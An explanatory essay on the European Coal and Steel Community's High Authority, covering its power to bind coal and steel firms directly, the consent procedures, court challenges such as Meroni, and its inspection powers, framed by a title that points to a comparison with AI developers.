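# The High Authority's direct powers over coal and steel firms, and what such powers over AI developers would mean

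## The Coal and Steel Community and the meaning of direct power over a firm

The European Coal and Steel Community (1952–2002) was an international organisation through which six states (Belgium, France, West Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) set up a common market in coal and steel. Its executive, the High Authority, could give legally binding orders to mining and steel companies in all six countries, whereas most international organisations can bind only their member governments.

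### Origins

On 9 May 1950 the French foreign minister, Robert Schuman, proposed that France and Germany place all their coal and steel production under a common authority, which other European countries could join. His text, which the Robert Schuman Foundation's *Declaration of 9th May* (2016) gives in full, began with peace. Armies needed steel for guns, ships and shells, and steelmakers needed coal to smelt the iron. Schuman said the coal and steel regions had long been devoted to making munitions and had been the most constant victims of them. If the two countries pooled this production, he argued, war between them would become "not merely unthinkable, but materially impossible".

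More immediately, Germany's neighbours also feared that a revived German industry might build another war machine, and they feared just as much that they would run short of steel for reconstruction (Alter and Steinberg, 2007, *The Theory and Reality of the European Coal and Steel Community*). During the occupation the Allies controlled German industry through the International Ruhr Authority. By 1949 it was clear that the United States wanted a sovereign Germany largely free of such oversight. Schuman's scheme offered a replacement in which France would accept the same supervision as Germany.

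The six governments signed the treaty in Paris on 18 April 1951. It entered into force on 23 July 1952 for a term of fifty years and expired on 23 July 2002, according to *The expiry of the ECSC Treaty* from CVCE, an online archive on European integration. The common market opened in 1953, in February for coal, iron ore and scrap and in May for steel, according to the Historical Archives of the European Union's *Communauté européenne du charbon et de l'acier. Haute Autorité*.

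Schuman's declaration had promised decisions that would "bind France, Germany and other member countries". That wording left open whether the High Authority could give orders to individual companies. The negotiators settled the point in the treaty and also placed limits on the new executive. Jean Monnet, the French planner who drafted the scheme and became the High Authority's first president, had wanted a body with wide powers of its own. The Dutch, as Alter and Steinberg recount, insisted on a council of ministers to control it.

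### The institutions

The High Authority had nine members, who served for six years and acted by majority vote, so five could carry a decision. The governments chose eight by agreement, and those eight elected the ninth. Under Article 9 of the treaty, printed in English in CVCE's *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951), members could not seek or accept instructions from any government or organisation, and each government promised not to try to influence them. Members also could not hold an interest in any coal or steel business during their term or for three years afterwards.

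The treaty gives the High Authority nine members, though some secondary accounts get the number wrong. Alter and Steinberg, for instance, write of a majority vote of "six members", which may be a slip for the six member states. In his 1961 article *Juridical and Institutional Aspects of the European Regional Communities*, the Paris law professor Paul Reuter traces the number to national bargaining. Every state needed at least one national on the body, and the total had to be odd. With seven seats, either Germany or France would have had two members and the other only one, and neither country would have agreed to that. Nine seats allowed two Germans, two Frenchmen, one Italian and four members from Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg.

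The High Authority worked alongside four other bodies. The Council had one minister from each government and was responsible for coordinating the High Authority's work with national economic policy. Some decisions needed its consent. The Assembly had 78 delegates from the national parliaments, who debated the High Authority's annual report and could force all nine High Authority members to resign by a two-thirds vote of censure. The Court had seven judges and could annul the High Authority's decisions. The Consultative Committee had 30 to 51 members, in three equal groups of producers, workers, and consumers and dealers, and gave the High Authority its opinion on proposed measures.

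In July 1967 the merger treaty, reproduced by Dipublico as *Treaty establishing a Single Council and a Single Commission*, replaced the High Authority and the executives of two younger organisations, the European Economic Community and the European Atomic Energy Community, with one Commission. The new Commission exercised the coal and steel powers under the terms of the Paris treaty until 2002, and a later consolidated text at Legal Tools, an online legal database, still lists among the institutions "a HIGH AUTHORITY (hereinafter referred to as 'the Commission')". The members' term fell from six years to four, and the governments now appointed all of them, leaving no seat for the members themselves to fill. The ban on instructions remained, but the new treaty dropped the word "supranational", which the drafters of 1951 had used for the members' functions. The Commission is thus the High Authority's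 legal successor, and today it also holds direct powers over some companies that train advanced AI models.

### An order to a steelworks

Direct power is an international body's legal power to bind a company without needing a national law to pass the duty on. To see how this differs from an ordinary treaty, suppose an international body wants a steelworks in Lorraine to report how many tonnes of steel it made last month.

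Under an ordinary treaty, the international body cannot legally order a French steelworks to do anything. The governments have promised one another to collect such figures, and each must keep that promise through its own law. The French parliament passes a law, or a ministry uses an existing one, and an official sends the steelworks a demand under it. If France does nothing, the steelworks has no duty to supply the figures. Other governments may complain to France, but the steelworks is not a party to that dispute. If France does act, French courts decide what the demand means and French officials decide how hard to press a manager who ignores it. A steelworks in the Ruhr may face a stricter or looser duty under a German law written to honour the same promise.

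The High Authority could give orders directly to a coal or steel firm. Such an order, which the treaty calls a decision, had to state reasons, and under Article 15 it bound the firm as soon as the firm was notified. No parliament had to vote on it first, and no ministry had to forward it. A firm that thought a decision unlawful could appeal to the Court within one month without asking its government to take up the case, but under Article 39 the decision stayed in force during the appeal unless the Court suspended it. The High Authority could also fine a firm that withheld its figures.

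The same treaty also imposed some obligations through the member states, so the two approaches can be compared within one legal text. For example, the Council could set upper and lower limits for tariffs on steel from outside the Community, each government chose its own tariff within those limits, and the High Authority could only suggest changes. When a government broke a treaty obligation, the High Authority could record the breach and set a deadline, but it then needed a two-thirds majority in the Council to withhold money from that government. It needed no Council vote to fine a steelworks for withholding its production figures.

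Reuter calls these two arrangements indirect and direct administration, and he explains why a state would agree to the direct kind. A government that has accepted common rules will worry that its neighbours' officials may twist them or apply them badly. It therefore submits to supervision by an outside body, as the lesser evil, to be sure that its neighbours are supervised too. The argument depends on governments distrusting one another's enforcement more than they dislike interference with their own firms, which they may not. Reuter was writing about rules against discrimination in transport rates, and he reported that the member states were still hesitating over them. He also counted jurisdiction over individuals and penalties on companies among the powers that countries do not generally give to international organisations.

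A power is "direct" here if its orders bind the firm itself, which doesn't mean that the power is strong. The Community had no police or bailiffs, as Reuter points out, and it could use force against a firm only through the national governments. A legal power may also go unused. Reuter thought that the High Authority's powers had turned out smaller in practice than on paper, partly because its members were divided and preferred to avoid responsibility. Looking back over the Community's full fifty years, Alter and Steinberg conclude that it "was mainly a paper tiger". These are serious criticisms of how the High Authority used its powers and what they achieved, but a firm that received a valid decision was still legally bound to obey it, however few decisions the High Authority sent.

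### Ownership and economic policy

The High Authority could give orders to coal and steel companies, but it did not own them. Article 83 said that the founding of the Community did not "in any way prejudice the regime of ownership" of the companies under it, as Schuman had promised in 1950. The High Authority acquired no shares in the mines and steelworks and no right to appoint their managers, and each country could still decide whether to nationalise an industry or sell it off. Part of the High Authority's income came from a levy on the firms' coal and steel production, which could not exceed one percent of the products' average value unless two thirds of the Council agreed. This levy was a tax and gave the High Authority no right to run the firms.

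Direct power also fell well short of governing even the two industries. Article 5 prescribed "limited direct intervention". The High Authority was to gather information, consult the people concerned, set general objectives, help finance investment and maintain normal conditions of competition, using as little administrative machinery as possible. It could act directly on production and the market only when absolutely necessary, and it had to publish its reasons. The Historical Archives of the European Union describe the Community's role as mainly indirect and carried out in cooperation with governments, with direct intervention reserved for a fall in demand or a shortage.

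Reuter warns that the common statement that coal and steel "came under" the Community is almost empty, because the Community held precise and limited powers over some matters touching coal and steel, while the states kept many others. Article 26 left general economic policy with the governments. They also kept most of trade policy towards countries outside the Community and, subject to rules against discrimination, the setting of transport rates. Alter and Steinberg find that the main distortions of the steel market came from exchange rates, national regulation and cheap government loans, which the Community was not set up to deal with. A steelworks could therefore be fully subject to the High Authority's orders while ministries in Paris or Bonn controlled much of what determined how well it did.

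### Who counted as a firm

Under Article 80, the treaty applied to any enterprise that produced coal or steel in the European territories of the member states. (The later English text held by CVCE uses "undertaking" instead of "enterprise", with no difference that matters here.) An annex listed the products that counted as coal and steel, and only a unanimous Council could add to the list. Companies that regularly traded in coal or steel counted as enterprises only for the rules on cartels and mergers, Articles 65 and 66, and for the information and appeals connected with those rules. Sellers to households and craft workshops were exempt from these provisions too.

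The definition of an undertaking applied to each legal person. In the Klöckner case, a dispute over steel companies within one group, the producers stressed that the parent controlled its subsidiaries tightly, owning all or nearly all their capital and deciding their investments. An Advocate General, one of the independent lawyers who advise the Court before it rules, thought such arguments pointless. In an opinion published by Sdu, he said that two legally distinct companies that both produced coal or steel were "necessarily two undertakings". On this reading, the High Authority dealt with each producing company separately, regardless of who owned it.

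A state-owned mine produces coal, so it is a firm under Article 80, and Article 83 leaves its ownership alone without exempting it from anything. The government that owns the mine also has a minister on the Council, who may be able to vote on some of the High Authority's measures. But the High Authority's orders go directly to the mine's managers, not through the ministry. Once a decision binds the mine, an instruction from the ministry to ignore it is no defence.

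The High Authority has no general power over a merchant that buys steel girders from a mill and sells them to builders, but the merchant falls under Article 65 if it agrees prices with rivals. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 8 February 1980* (1980) dealt with a price-fixing system among German stockholders, the wholesalers who sell rolled steel from their own warehouses. Some trading companies were harder to classify. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 14 September 1981* (1981) held that Krupp Handel, the trading subsidiary of a group that also made steel, was an undertaking under Article 80. It held that Etmofina, part of the Petrofina group, was not, after noting that the group worked mainly in oil.

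A car maker might use more steel than any merchant handled, but buying steel did not bring it under the High Authority's direct powers. It produced cars, which were not on the treaty's list of products, and it did not distribute steel. The High Authority therefore could not tell it how many cars to build or what to charge for them. Like any consumer, the car maker could send the High Authority its observations, and people from steel-using industries could sit on the Consultative Committee.

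The limit of the Community's jurisdiction is harder to find when a manufacturer makes its own metal. In 1959 the Court heard a complaint from the Société des Fonderies de Pont-à-Mousson, a French company with four foundries. Lagrange (1959), in *Opinion of Mr advocate general Lagrange*, told the judges that they were considering the treaty's definition of coal and steel for the first time, and that the whole problem involved highly technical considerations. At its largest foundry the company used molten pig iron from its own blast furnaces, thanks to nearby iron mines. Other foundries melted their metal in simpler furnaces called cupolas. According to the case report at lagen.nu, the parties disputed whether this molten iron was a Community product, and whether the way the works was built and run put the company outside the Community's jurisdiction. A car maker with its own blast furnaces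 would have raised the same questions.

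## Binding decisions: what the High Authority could order, and with whose consent

The High Authority issued three kinds of formal act: decisions, recommendations and opinions. Under Article 14 of the treaty (English text at CVCE), a decision bound its recipient in every detail. A recommendation bound the recipient to an aim but let it choose the means. An opinion was not binding, except in one case involving investment plans.

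Despite their name, recommendations were legally binding on firms. Steelworks, for instance, calculated their prices from a chosen place, called the base point. If a firm chose an odd base point to get around the pricing rules, the High Authority could recommend a change under Article 60, and the firm could then move to any base point that fixed the problem. Under Article 68, the High Authority could send a recommendation to a firm that sold cheaply because it paid abnormally low wages. If the firm did not comply, the High Authority could fine it up to twice the labour costs it had wrongly saved. Wherever the treaty allowed a decision, the High Authority could issue a recommendation instead.

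### How a decision came to bind a firm

Several of the High Authority's first decisions each concerned a single firm. *The Competence of the Court*, a book chapter on the Community's judges, cites five from 1953. One covered the price scales of Laura en Vereeniging, a mining company at Eijgelshoven in the Netherlands. It appeared in the Official Journal, the Community's gazette, on 13 March 1953.

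To issue an order of this kind, the High Authority needed a treaty article that gave it the power, and it had to consult anyone that article named. If it set the Consultative Committee a deadline, it had to allow at least ten days. The members then voted. The written order had to give reasons and refer to any opinions the High Authority was required to obtain. Article 15 made the order binding once the company was notified, so printing it in the Official Journal served only to inform others.

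A general decision laid down a rule for a whole class of firms, such as the rule that steelmakers must publish their price lists. The rule took effect when it was published in the Official Journal. The High Authority did not have to notify each firm, and firms had to obey the rule even if their managers had not read it.

The duty to give reasons let the firm see what it had to answer and let the Court check the argument. The judges did not enforce it very strictly. Maurice Lagrange, the Advocate General who had helped to draft the treaty's provisions on the Court, described their practice in July 1960 in *The Role of the Court of Justice of the European Communities*. He said they asked little of the High Authority's reasoning unless they needed more to do their own job. They were stricter, for example, about decisions authorising cartels, because Article 65 allowed such agreements only on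 narrow conditions.

### Who had to agree

The High Authority could issue some orders without anyone's agreement. For others it had to ask for advice, which it could reject, and for the most intrusive it needed the Council's formal consent.

| Consent needed | What the High Authority could do | Article |
|---|---|---|
| None | Demand data and check it | 47 |
| None | Give opinions on investment plans | 54 |
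| None | Authorise or forbid cartel agreements and mergers | 65, 66 |
| None | Fine firms that broke the rules | 47, 54, 58, 59, 64–66, 68 |
| Advice of the Consultative Committee and the Council | Fix maximum or minimum prices | 61 |
| Advice of the Consultative Committee and the Council | Define forbidden pricing practices | 60 |
| Concurrence of the Council, after advice from the Consultative Committee | Impose production quotas in a manifest crisis | 58 |
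| Concurrence of the Council, after advice from the Consultative Committee | Restrict exports during a shortage | 59 |
| Unanimous Council | Set up a compulsory fund among firms | 53 |
| Unanimous Council, after advice from the Consultative Committee | Act in a case that the treaty did not foresee | 95 |

Even where it needed no consent, the High Authority had to hear a firm before fining it. If a merger involved a company outside coal and steel, it also had to ask the government concerned for comments.

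If the High Authority judged that a manifest crisis existed or was imminent, it could set a minimum price for steel even if all six ministers advised against it. It needed the Council's concurrence to limit the tonnage that firms produced in the same crisis, and the Council refused in 1959. Both measures protect producers from collapsing prices, but governments kept a veto over limits on how much each firm could make.

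Under Article 28, concurrence normally required four of the six ministers' votes, including at least one from a state that produced at least 20 percent of the Community's coal and steel by value. If the ministers split three to three, the proposal could still pass if the High Authority maintained it after a second reading and two states above the 20 percent threshold supported it.

In practice governments had more influence than these rules suggest. Lagrange reports that the High Authority generally made decisions after extensive joint research, or at least close consultation with the Council, even when the treaty did not require concurrence. Much of this work went through a Coordinating Committee of national civil servants that the treaty did not provide for. Lagrange calls the results "negotiated decisions". Negotiation did not change their legal force, and firms still received their orders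 from the High Authority.

### Shortages and unforeseen cases

Most measures that required the Council's consent could not go ahead if ministers disagreed. Under Article 59, which covered serious shortages, disagreement did not prevent action. Alter and Steinberg note that Monnet had drafted the treaty with scarce supplies in mind, and a deadlock over who should get coal could have stopped factories.

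If the High Authority found a serious shortage that indirect measures could not cure, it told the Council and, unless the Council unanimously decided otherwise, proposed measures. The Council could then, also unanimously, rank the users and divide the available coal and steel among the coal and steel industries, exports and other consumers. Based on that ranking, the High Authority drew up production programmes that firms had to carry out. A firm that failed to make or deliver what its programme prescribed could be fined up to twice the value of the missing goods.

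If the ministers could not agree, the High Authority divided the supplies among the member states itself, according to their consumption and exports and regardless of where the coal or steel was produced. A single government could therefore block the common ranking but not keep the coal mined on its territory out of the common pool. The fallback was less direct in one respect, because each government distributed its country's share at home, and the High Authority dealt with individual firms only when it shared out the part reserved for the coal and steel industries. The production programmes also depended on the Council's ranking, so a deadlock seems to have left the High Authority able to allocate goods but unable to order firms to make them.

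In unforeseen cases, Article 95 let the High Authority issue any decision or recommendation needed to achieve one of the treaty's purposes. The High Authority had to consult the Consultative Committee, get the consent of all six ministers, and set any penalties in the same act. A second procedure in Article 95 allowed limited changes to the High Authority's powers without a new treaty. It required a joint proposal by the High Authority and five sixths of the Council, a favourable opinion from the Court, and three quarters of the votes cast in the Assembly. By July 1960 the Community had used this procedure once, to extend aid for workers who had lost their jobs as the coal market changed.

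### What a firm could argue in court

Under Article 33, a firm could ask the Court to annul a decision addressed to it on four grounds: that the High Authority had no legal power to act, had broken an essential rule of procedure, had violated the treaty or a related rule of law, or had misused its powers. Misuse of powers, which the 1951 English text calls "abuse of power", means using a power for a purpose other than the one for which the treaty granted it. If the High Authority had issued a price order without consulting the Consultative Committee, a firm could have challenged the order on procedural grounds even if the price was sensible.

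A firm could challenge a general decision with only one of these four arguments, namely that the High Authority had misused its powers in a way that affected the firm itself. Member states and the Council could use all four against any decision. The drafters expected governments to look after their own companies' wider interests, and Lagrange describes this as a principle carried over from international law.

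The Court read these limits generously. In 1955 it held that a firm could challenge a general decision simply by formally alleging a misuse of powers that affected it. By 1958 it required slightly more. The applicant had to give relevant reasons for believing that a misuse had occurred, according to the case summary *Syndicat De La Siderurgie Du Centre-Midi v ECSC High Authority*. The Court also let firms challenge an individual decision addressed to someone else if it affected them.

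The Court had less freedom to question economic judgements. Under Article 33 it could not review the High Authority's conclusions from economic facts unless the applicant alleged a misuse of powers or a clear misreading of the law. The High Authority could impose production quotas only in a "manifest crisis", and *The Competence of the Court* points out that it was unclear whether judges who could not study the economic facts could ask if a crisis was manifest.

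The one-month limit for suing ran from the day after notification for an individual decision, and from the fifteenth day after publication for a general one. A firm had to obey the decision unless the Court suspended it, and could request suspension only if it had also filed its main appeal. The treaty made an exception for orders to break up an unlawful merger, which an appeal suspended automatically, presumably because a company is hard to reassemble after its parts are sold. Governments also had to obey decisions while their appeals were pending. In March 1960 the Court ruled that West Germany had acted illegally by waiting for a judgment before carrying out decisions on railway rates.

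Suspending a High Authority decision was of little obvious use to a firm if the decision was a refusal, because the firm would still lack permission. In *Comptoirs de Vente du Charbon de la Ruhr v. The High Authority* (1960), coal sellers asked the Court of Justice to suspend a refusal to authorise their trading rules, which raised the question of whether the Court could grant a provisional authorisation itself.

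When a firm won its challenge to a decision, Article 34 required the judges to send the matter back to the High Authority rather than make a new decision themselves. The High Authority then had to take whatever steps the judgment required. If the unlawful decision involved a fault and caused the firm a direct and particular injury, the High Authority also had to make fair redress.

### The scrap fund and the Meroni judgment

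A dispute over scrap metal tested the limits of these powers. Steelworks melt scrap to make new steel, and in the 1950s the Community did not have enough scrap. Italy had no ore mines and relied heavily on it. Italy had bought freely from France and Germany until their surplus ran short, and American scrap cost more. Without intervention, sellers inside the Community could have raised their prices to the American level.

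The High Authority responded with an equalisation scheme, which made every steelworks that used scrap share the extra cost of imports. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tonne of scrap costs 40 dollars inside the Community and 60 dollars from America, and that one tonne in five comes from America. A charge of 4 dollars on every tonne raises enough to reimburse importers for the 20-dollar difference. Every buyer then pays 44 dollars a tonne, wherever the scrap comes from.

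The ferrous scrap scheme was compulsory, so Article 53 required the Council's unanimous consent, which the Council gave. The High Authority left two private bodies in Brussels to run the scheme, the Joint Bureau of Ferrous Scrap Consumers and the Imported Ferrous Scrap Equalization Fund, both set up by the major steel producers. These bodies fixed the rates that all firms had to pay, and their unanimous decisions were final unless the High Authority vetoed them. If a firm did not pay, the fund asked the High Authority to issue an enforceable decision against it.

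Two medium-sized Italian steel companies, both named Meroni, did not pay the charges. The High Authority sent each of them a decision demanding the money, and both sued, in Cases 9/56 and 10/56. They complained that the decisions did not explain how the sums were calculated. According to the case file, which Patrin (2021) examined in the Court of Justice's archives for *Meroni Behind the Scenes*, they also said that large companies dominated the Brussels bodies and that the charges would drive small firms to "total economic collapse". The Court's judgment in *Meroni v High Authority* (1958) also deals with their arguments that the calculations were inaccurate and that the High Authority should not have handed over its powers at all.

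The complaint about handing over powers was an attack on the general decision that governed the scheme, Decision 14/55 of March 1955. The one-month period for challenging that decision had long passed, and even a firm that sued in time could have alleged only a misuse of powers. The Court nevertheless allowed the argument, holding that a firm challenging an individual decision could also contest the general decision on which it rested, on all four grounds. Lagrange thought this very important, because it gave firms in this situation the same rights as member states to dispute the legality of the High Authority's acts. A firm could therefore wait until the High Authority applied a new regulation to it, instead of having to spot every flaw within weeks of publication.

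The High Authority defended itself badly at first. It claimed that it merely adopted the Brussels bodies' figures and could not explain them further without interfering in those bodies' work. If that was right, a firm could challenge neither the private bodies, which were outside the Court's reach, nor the High Authority, which disclaimed responsibility for the figures. In the summer of 1957 the High Authority brought in a law professor, Alberto Trabucchi, and began to argue instead that the Brussels bodies only applied criteria already laid down in its own general decision. Patrin finds that the judges barely considered this second defence and based their ruling on the first.

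On 13 June 1958 the Court annulled both demands for payment because the High Authority had given the Brussels bodies wider powers than it had itself. The High Authority's own decisions had to state reasons, and firms could contest them in court. The judges went further than the case required and held that the High Authority could delegate only "clearly defined executive powers", subject to strict review against objective criteria. It could not delegate discretion, because the balance of powers among the Community's institutions itself protected firms. The Advocate General, Karl Roemer, would probably have accepted the delegation if firms had kept their legal protection. As Lagrange explains, some of the Brussels bodies' decisions, such as fixing the compensatory price, amounted to real intervention in the market, and they did not become the High Authority's own decisions merely because it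 had not vetoed them.

After the Community had ended, the United Kingdom relied on the Meroni rule to challenge the power of an EU agency, the European Securities and Markets Authority, to restrict short selling (betting that a share will fall). The Court confirmed in 2014 that the rule applied to EU agencies but found that this agency's powers were narrow enough to satisfy it. Patrin considers the line between discretion and defined executive power problematic and inflexible. Still, an international regulator that wants to use an industry's expertise faces the same difficulty, because the firms that know enough to set a fair charge also compete with the firms that must pay it.

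The judges were far more tolerant when firms disputed the High Authority's economic choices. The original scheme had encouraged steelworks to waste scrap. In the example above, an extra tonne must come from America at 60 dollars, yet its buyer pays only 44. The High Authority changed the formula to penalise firms that used more scrap than in a reference period, hoping they would switch to pig iron. Belgian, German and French steelmakers sued. Those with electric or Martin furnaces, which ran almost entirely on scrap, argued that the new formula broke the treaty's promises of low prices and room to expand. The High Authority replied that the treaty also required it to prevent the exhaustion of natural resources.

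The steelmakers also made a sharper legal argument. Scrap was in short supply, and Article 59 of the treaty set out a procedure for shortages, with its own safeguards. They argued that the High Authority had used a financial scheme to avoid that procedure. On 21 June 1958, eight days after Meroni, the Court upheld the High Authority. It said that when the treaty's aims conflicted, the High Authority could temporarily prefer whichever aim the economic circumstances justified. Choosing one power over another would be a misuse only if the High Authority did so exclusively or mainly to escape a procedure laid down for the situation. Together, the two judgments closely controlled who made a decision but left the decision-maker a good deal of freedom over its content.

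### When a letter counted as a decision

All these rights required a decision or recommendation to challenge. In 1956 West Germany began to pay its underground coal miners a tax-free bonus out of public funds. The High Authority objected because the treaty banned subsidies. The German government proposed to offset the benefit by making the mining companies take over contributions that the state had been paying to the miners' pension fund. The High Authority accepted. A group of Dutch coal mines in Limburg, which competed with the German mines, sued in September 1957.

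In Case 17/57, the Court of Justice ruled in February 1959 that the Dutch mines had no decision to challenge (Carret, *Distribution of Power and Ordered Competition*, 2023). According to the headnote of *De Gazamenlijke Steenkolanmijnen in Limburg v. The High Authority* (1959), the High Authority had written to the German government that Germany would no longer be in breach of the treaty if certain conditions were met. The letter affected the mines' business but did not yet settle anything in law.

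Article 35 offered another route when the High Authority failed to act. A firm could formally request a decision, wait two months, treat silence as a refusal, and sue within one more month. The firm could not skip the request, according to the case summary *De Gezamenlijke Steenkolemijnen In Limburg v ECSC High Authority*, because the request gave the High Authority notice and started the two-month period. After another exchange of letters, the Dutch mines sued again, in Case 30/59, and won in February 1961. The Court held that the German miners' bonus was part of the cost of producing coal and that a state which paid it was subsidising its mines. By then the miners had been receiving the bonus for five years, and the judgment still sent the matter back to the High Authority.

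In an earlier case, the Court treated part of a letter from the High Authority as a decision that firms could appeal, even though the High Authority had published it in the "Information" section of the Official Journal. Belgian coal companies had challenged the letter, which was sent to the Belgian government on 28 May 1955 and adjusted a scheme of payments to Belgian mines. The results probably differed because the Belgian letter changed the terms of a scheme already in force, whereas the German one described what would follow if Germany did what it had promised.

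Firms did not always know whether a letter was a decision. In 1958 a group of them asked the Court of Justice to annul a letter to the scrap office "if and in so far as" it was a decision. In another scrap case, the High Authority told the Court that its letter to a steel company had only reported the conclusions of preliminary inquiries. This uncertainty was dangerous because a firm had only one month to sue. It might lose its right to appeal if it waited for something more official, or lose the case if it sued before there was a decision. Firms seem to have had some protection, since according to the headnote of the Court's *Société Métallurgique de Knutange v. The High Authority* (1960), the High Authority could not deny that a decision existed once it had confirmed the substance of an earlier notice.

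### How often firms went to court

A firm's main lawful way to resist an order was to appeal to the Court. Lagrange counted 154 appeals by 15 July 1960. The applicants had withdrawn 28, the Court had ruled on 106, and 20 were pending. Firms and their associations brought cases freely, but governments seldom did. He says this was because national interests clashed less often than those of different industries, such as coal producers and the steelmakers who bought their coal. He adds that a minister who had helped to negotiate a decision would hesitate to attack it on the day it appeared.

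The number of separate disputes was much smaller, about 50 by Lagrange's estimate, because many firms filed parallel cases over the same measure. German companies brought 18 joined cases over railway rates alone. Fourteen judgments concerned the institutions' own employees rather than coal or steel firms. According to Patrin, Meroni's lawyer, Arturo Cottrau, represented Italian coal and steel companies in more than sixty proceedings during his career.

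The total also does not measure how often the High Authority overstepped its powers, because it includes cases that firms lost and cases against inaction. A withdrawal could mean several things. Italian steelmakers, for example, dropped their challenge to the joint selling of Ruhr coal after the sellers gave them some of what they wanted, so the Court never ruled on the main issue. Lagrange thought the High Authority's usual fault was timidity. Alter and Steinberg draw a harsher conclusion from the lawsuits, that the High Authority was the only party truly held to the Community's rules.

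Firms could also disobey, which a count of appeals does not include. During the recession of 1953, steelmakers gave discounts from the price lists that the High Authority had made them publish. It could have punished them, but it would have had to punish almost every producer in the common market. Instead, without an appeal from the steelmakers, it allowed prices to differ from the published lists by up to 2.5 percent. The French government and other applicants challenged this concession in the first cases to reach the Court, which annulled it in December 1954.

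## The power to demand data and inspect firms

To catch a steelmaker giving secret discounts, the High Authority had to compare the steelmaker's published price list with its invoices. Only the seller and the buyer had the invoices, but Article 47 of the treaty let the High Authority demand such papers. Most of its other powers depended on this one, because it could not tax output, share out the cost of scrap or judge a merger without figures from the firms.

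In the English text that the European Commission (1977) later attached to an inspection order, the article let the High Authority collect whatever information its work called for and "have any necessary checks made". The High Authority had to keep professional secrets, in particular a firm's commercial relations and the breakdown of its costs. Within that limit, it had to publish data that governments or other interested parties might find useful. A firm that evaded a decision under the article, or knowingly gave false information, could be fined.

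A firm could also sue the High Authority for damages over a leak. Under the text at CVCE, the firm had to show that the breach of secrecy had harmed it. That could be hard to prove, because a rival that knew a steelworks' costs might have learned them from a former manager or a supplier rather than from the High Authority.

### What firms reported

Firms had to supply each set of figures for a particular task. The treaty spreads these tasks over many articles, so it has no single list of the required figures.

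| What firms reported or published | What the High Authority needed it for | Article |
|---|---|---|
| Price lists and conditions of sale | Preventing discrimination between buyers | 60 |
| Sales priced to match an offer from outside the Community | Preventing abuse of the right to match such offers | 60 |
| Output of coal and steel | Calculating the levy | 50 |
| Scrap bought | Sharing the extra cost of imports | 53 |
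| Investment plans, when asked | Giving opinions on them | 54 |
| Certain agreements and mergers | Applying the rules on cartels and concentrations | 65, 66 |
| Wage cuts | Preventing competition through abnormally low pay | 68 |

Steelworks declared their scrap purchases every month on form 2/50, according to the Court of Justice in a case about unpaid scrap charges. Other reports were triggered by particular events, such as wage cuts.

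The High Authority needed more sensitive figures for some tasks. Under Article 62, it could authorise payments between mines so that the price of coal did not have to cover the costs of the most expensive mine still needed. It could hardly judge these payments without knowing what each mine spent to produce a tonne.

Article 48 told the High Authority to "normally call upon producers' associations" for information, provided that these associations gave workers and consumers a satisfactory place in their organisation. An association could do this by admitting them to its leadership or to an advisory committee. Working through associations let the High Authority, which was meant to stay small, use offices that already knew the firms. Associations also had to give the High Authority any information it needed about their own activities, with a copy to their government.

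But the associations also represented the firms' interests. Whenever the treaty required the High Authority to hear the Consultative Committee, any association could submit its members' comments on the proposed measure. Advocate General Lagrange thought it absolutely necessary that associations could also defend their members' collective interests in court. An association might therefore supply the figures behind a measure and then argue against it. Membership was voluntary, so an association could not speak for every producer. The High Authority also had to use its own powers to compel a firm to answer.

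Steelmakers had long shared information with one another. Kaiser recounts in *Transnational Practices Governing European Integration* that their first international cartel, for rails, dated from 1884. He finds that officials close to the industry, and its representatives on the Consultative Committee, brought the cartels' habits into the Community. Tony Rollman, the High Authority's director for steel, had worked for the secretariat of the International Steel Cartel in 1935–36. Such men knew the industry's figures well. But sending cost figures to an association run by competitors was awkward for a firm that wanted to keep those figures from them, and the duty of secrecy in Article 47 named only the High Authority.

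### The inspection at Brescia

Article 86 gave the High Authority's inspectors the same powers on a firm's premises as the country's own law gave its tax officials, so their powers differed from country to country. *Opinion of mr advocate-general Roemer* (1960) compared several of the national laws. French tax inspectors could arrive unannounced. German ones could examine a company's books even without any sign of irregularity. In Italy, officials visiting business premises needed a special authorisation that stated the purpose of the visit. The High Authority had to tell the member state about each visit, and national officials could assist if either asked.

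Roemer was advising the Court on Case 31/59, a dispute between the High Authority and an Italian company, Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia. The company made steel in one works and engineering equipment, mainly for power stations, in another. The two works had belonged to separate companies. The merged company published a single balance sheet and a single profit and loss account, although only the steelworks came under the treaty.

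In September 1958 the High Authority gave one of its inspectors a written order to examine the company. Three experts worked on the premises from 11 to 24 October and for three more days in November. They stopped when the managers refused to provide accounts that covered both works.

In February 1959 a member of the High Authority wrote to the company that the Authority's inspectors had the same rights as Italian tax officials and still needed papers such as bank statements and the sales account. The company answered a week later that it had opened all the steelworks' records and produced every bank statement the inspectors had specifically requested. It objected to handing over the profit and loss account because that account also covered the engineering works. It asked the High Authority to consider, as a matter of principle, whether a company with mixed production could keep at least part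 of its other business free from inspection.

The High Authority replied with a formal decision on 15 April 1959. The decision required the company to make available "all the books and accounts of the company" during working hours and give the inspectors whatever information they needed. The High Authority argued that nobody could separate the accounts of a mixed company, so it had to see all of them to check prices and turnover.

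The company sued and asked the Court of Justice to suspend the decision in the meantime. It argued that if the inspection later proved unlawful, the duty of secrecy would not protect what the inspectors had learned. The Court's president rejected this argument on 26 June 1959 in *Acciaieria e Tubificio di Brescia v High Authority*. He reasoned that if the High Authority had to protect information obtained lawfully, it had all the more reason to protect information obtained unlawfully. The company also complained that its lawsuit would lose its purpose once the inspectors had read the books. The president answered that the Court would still have to decide whether the High Authority was entitled to them. This was true, but even if the company won, the inspectors would still know what they had read.

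Roemer advised the judges to annul the decision. He thought the High Authority could request information whenever its work might generally require it. But he thought inspection intruded much further into a business, and the treaty prescribed limited intervention, so the High Authority should inspect only if a firm had refused information or there was good reason to think its answers were wrong or incomplete. He made an exception for the levy, which amounted to a tax. When collecting it, the High Authority could inspect without special grounds, as national tax offices did.

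The High Authority read Article 86 as giving it a tax inspector's full powers for all its tasks. Roemer thought it settled only how inspectors carried out the inspections that Article 47 allowed. His reading protects firms from speculative searches, but it also makes hidden discounts harder to find, because an inspector would need grounds for suspicion before looking at the invoices that might provide those grounds.

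Roemer accepted part of the High Authority's argument about the mixed accounts. A company could record a steel sale in the books of its engineering division, and an inspector who never saw those books would miss it. He would have let the High Authority look beyond coal and steel, but only if it had some reason to suspect an error or a deliberate irregularity, and here it had given none. It also did not need the profit and loss account to value the company's steel, since it could do that from sales and stocks.

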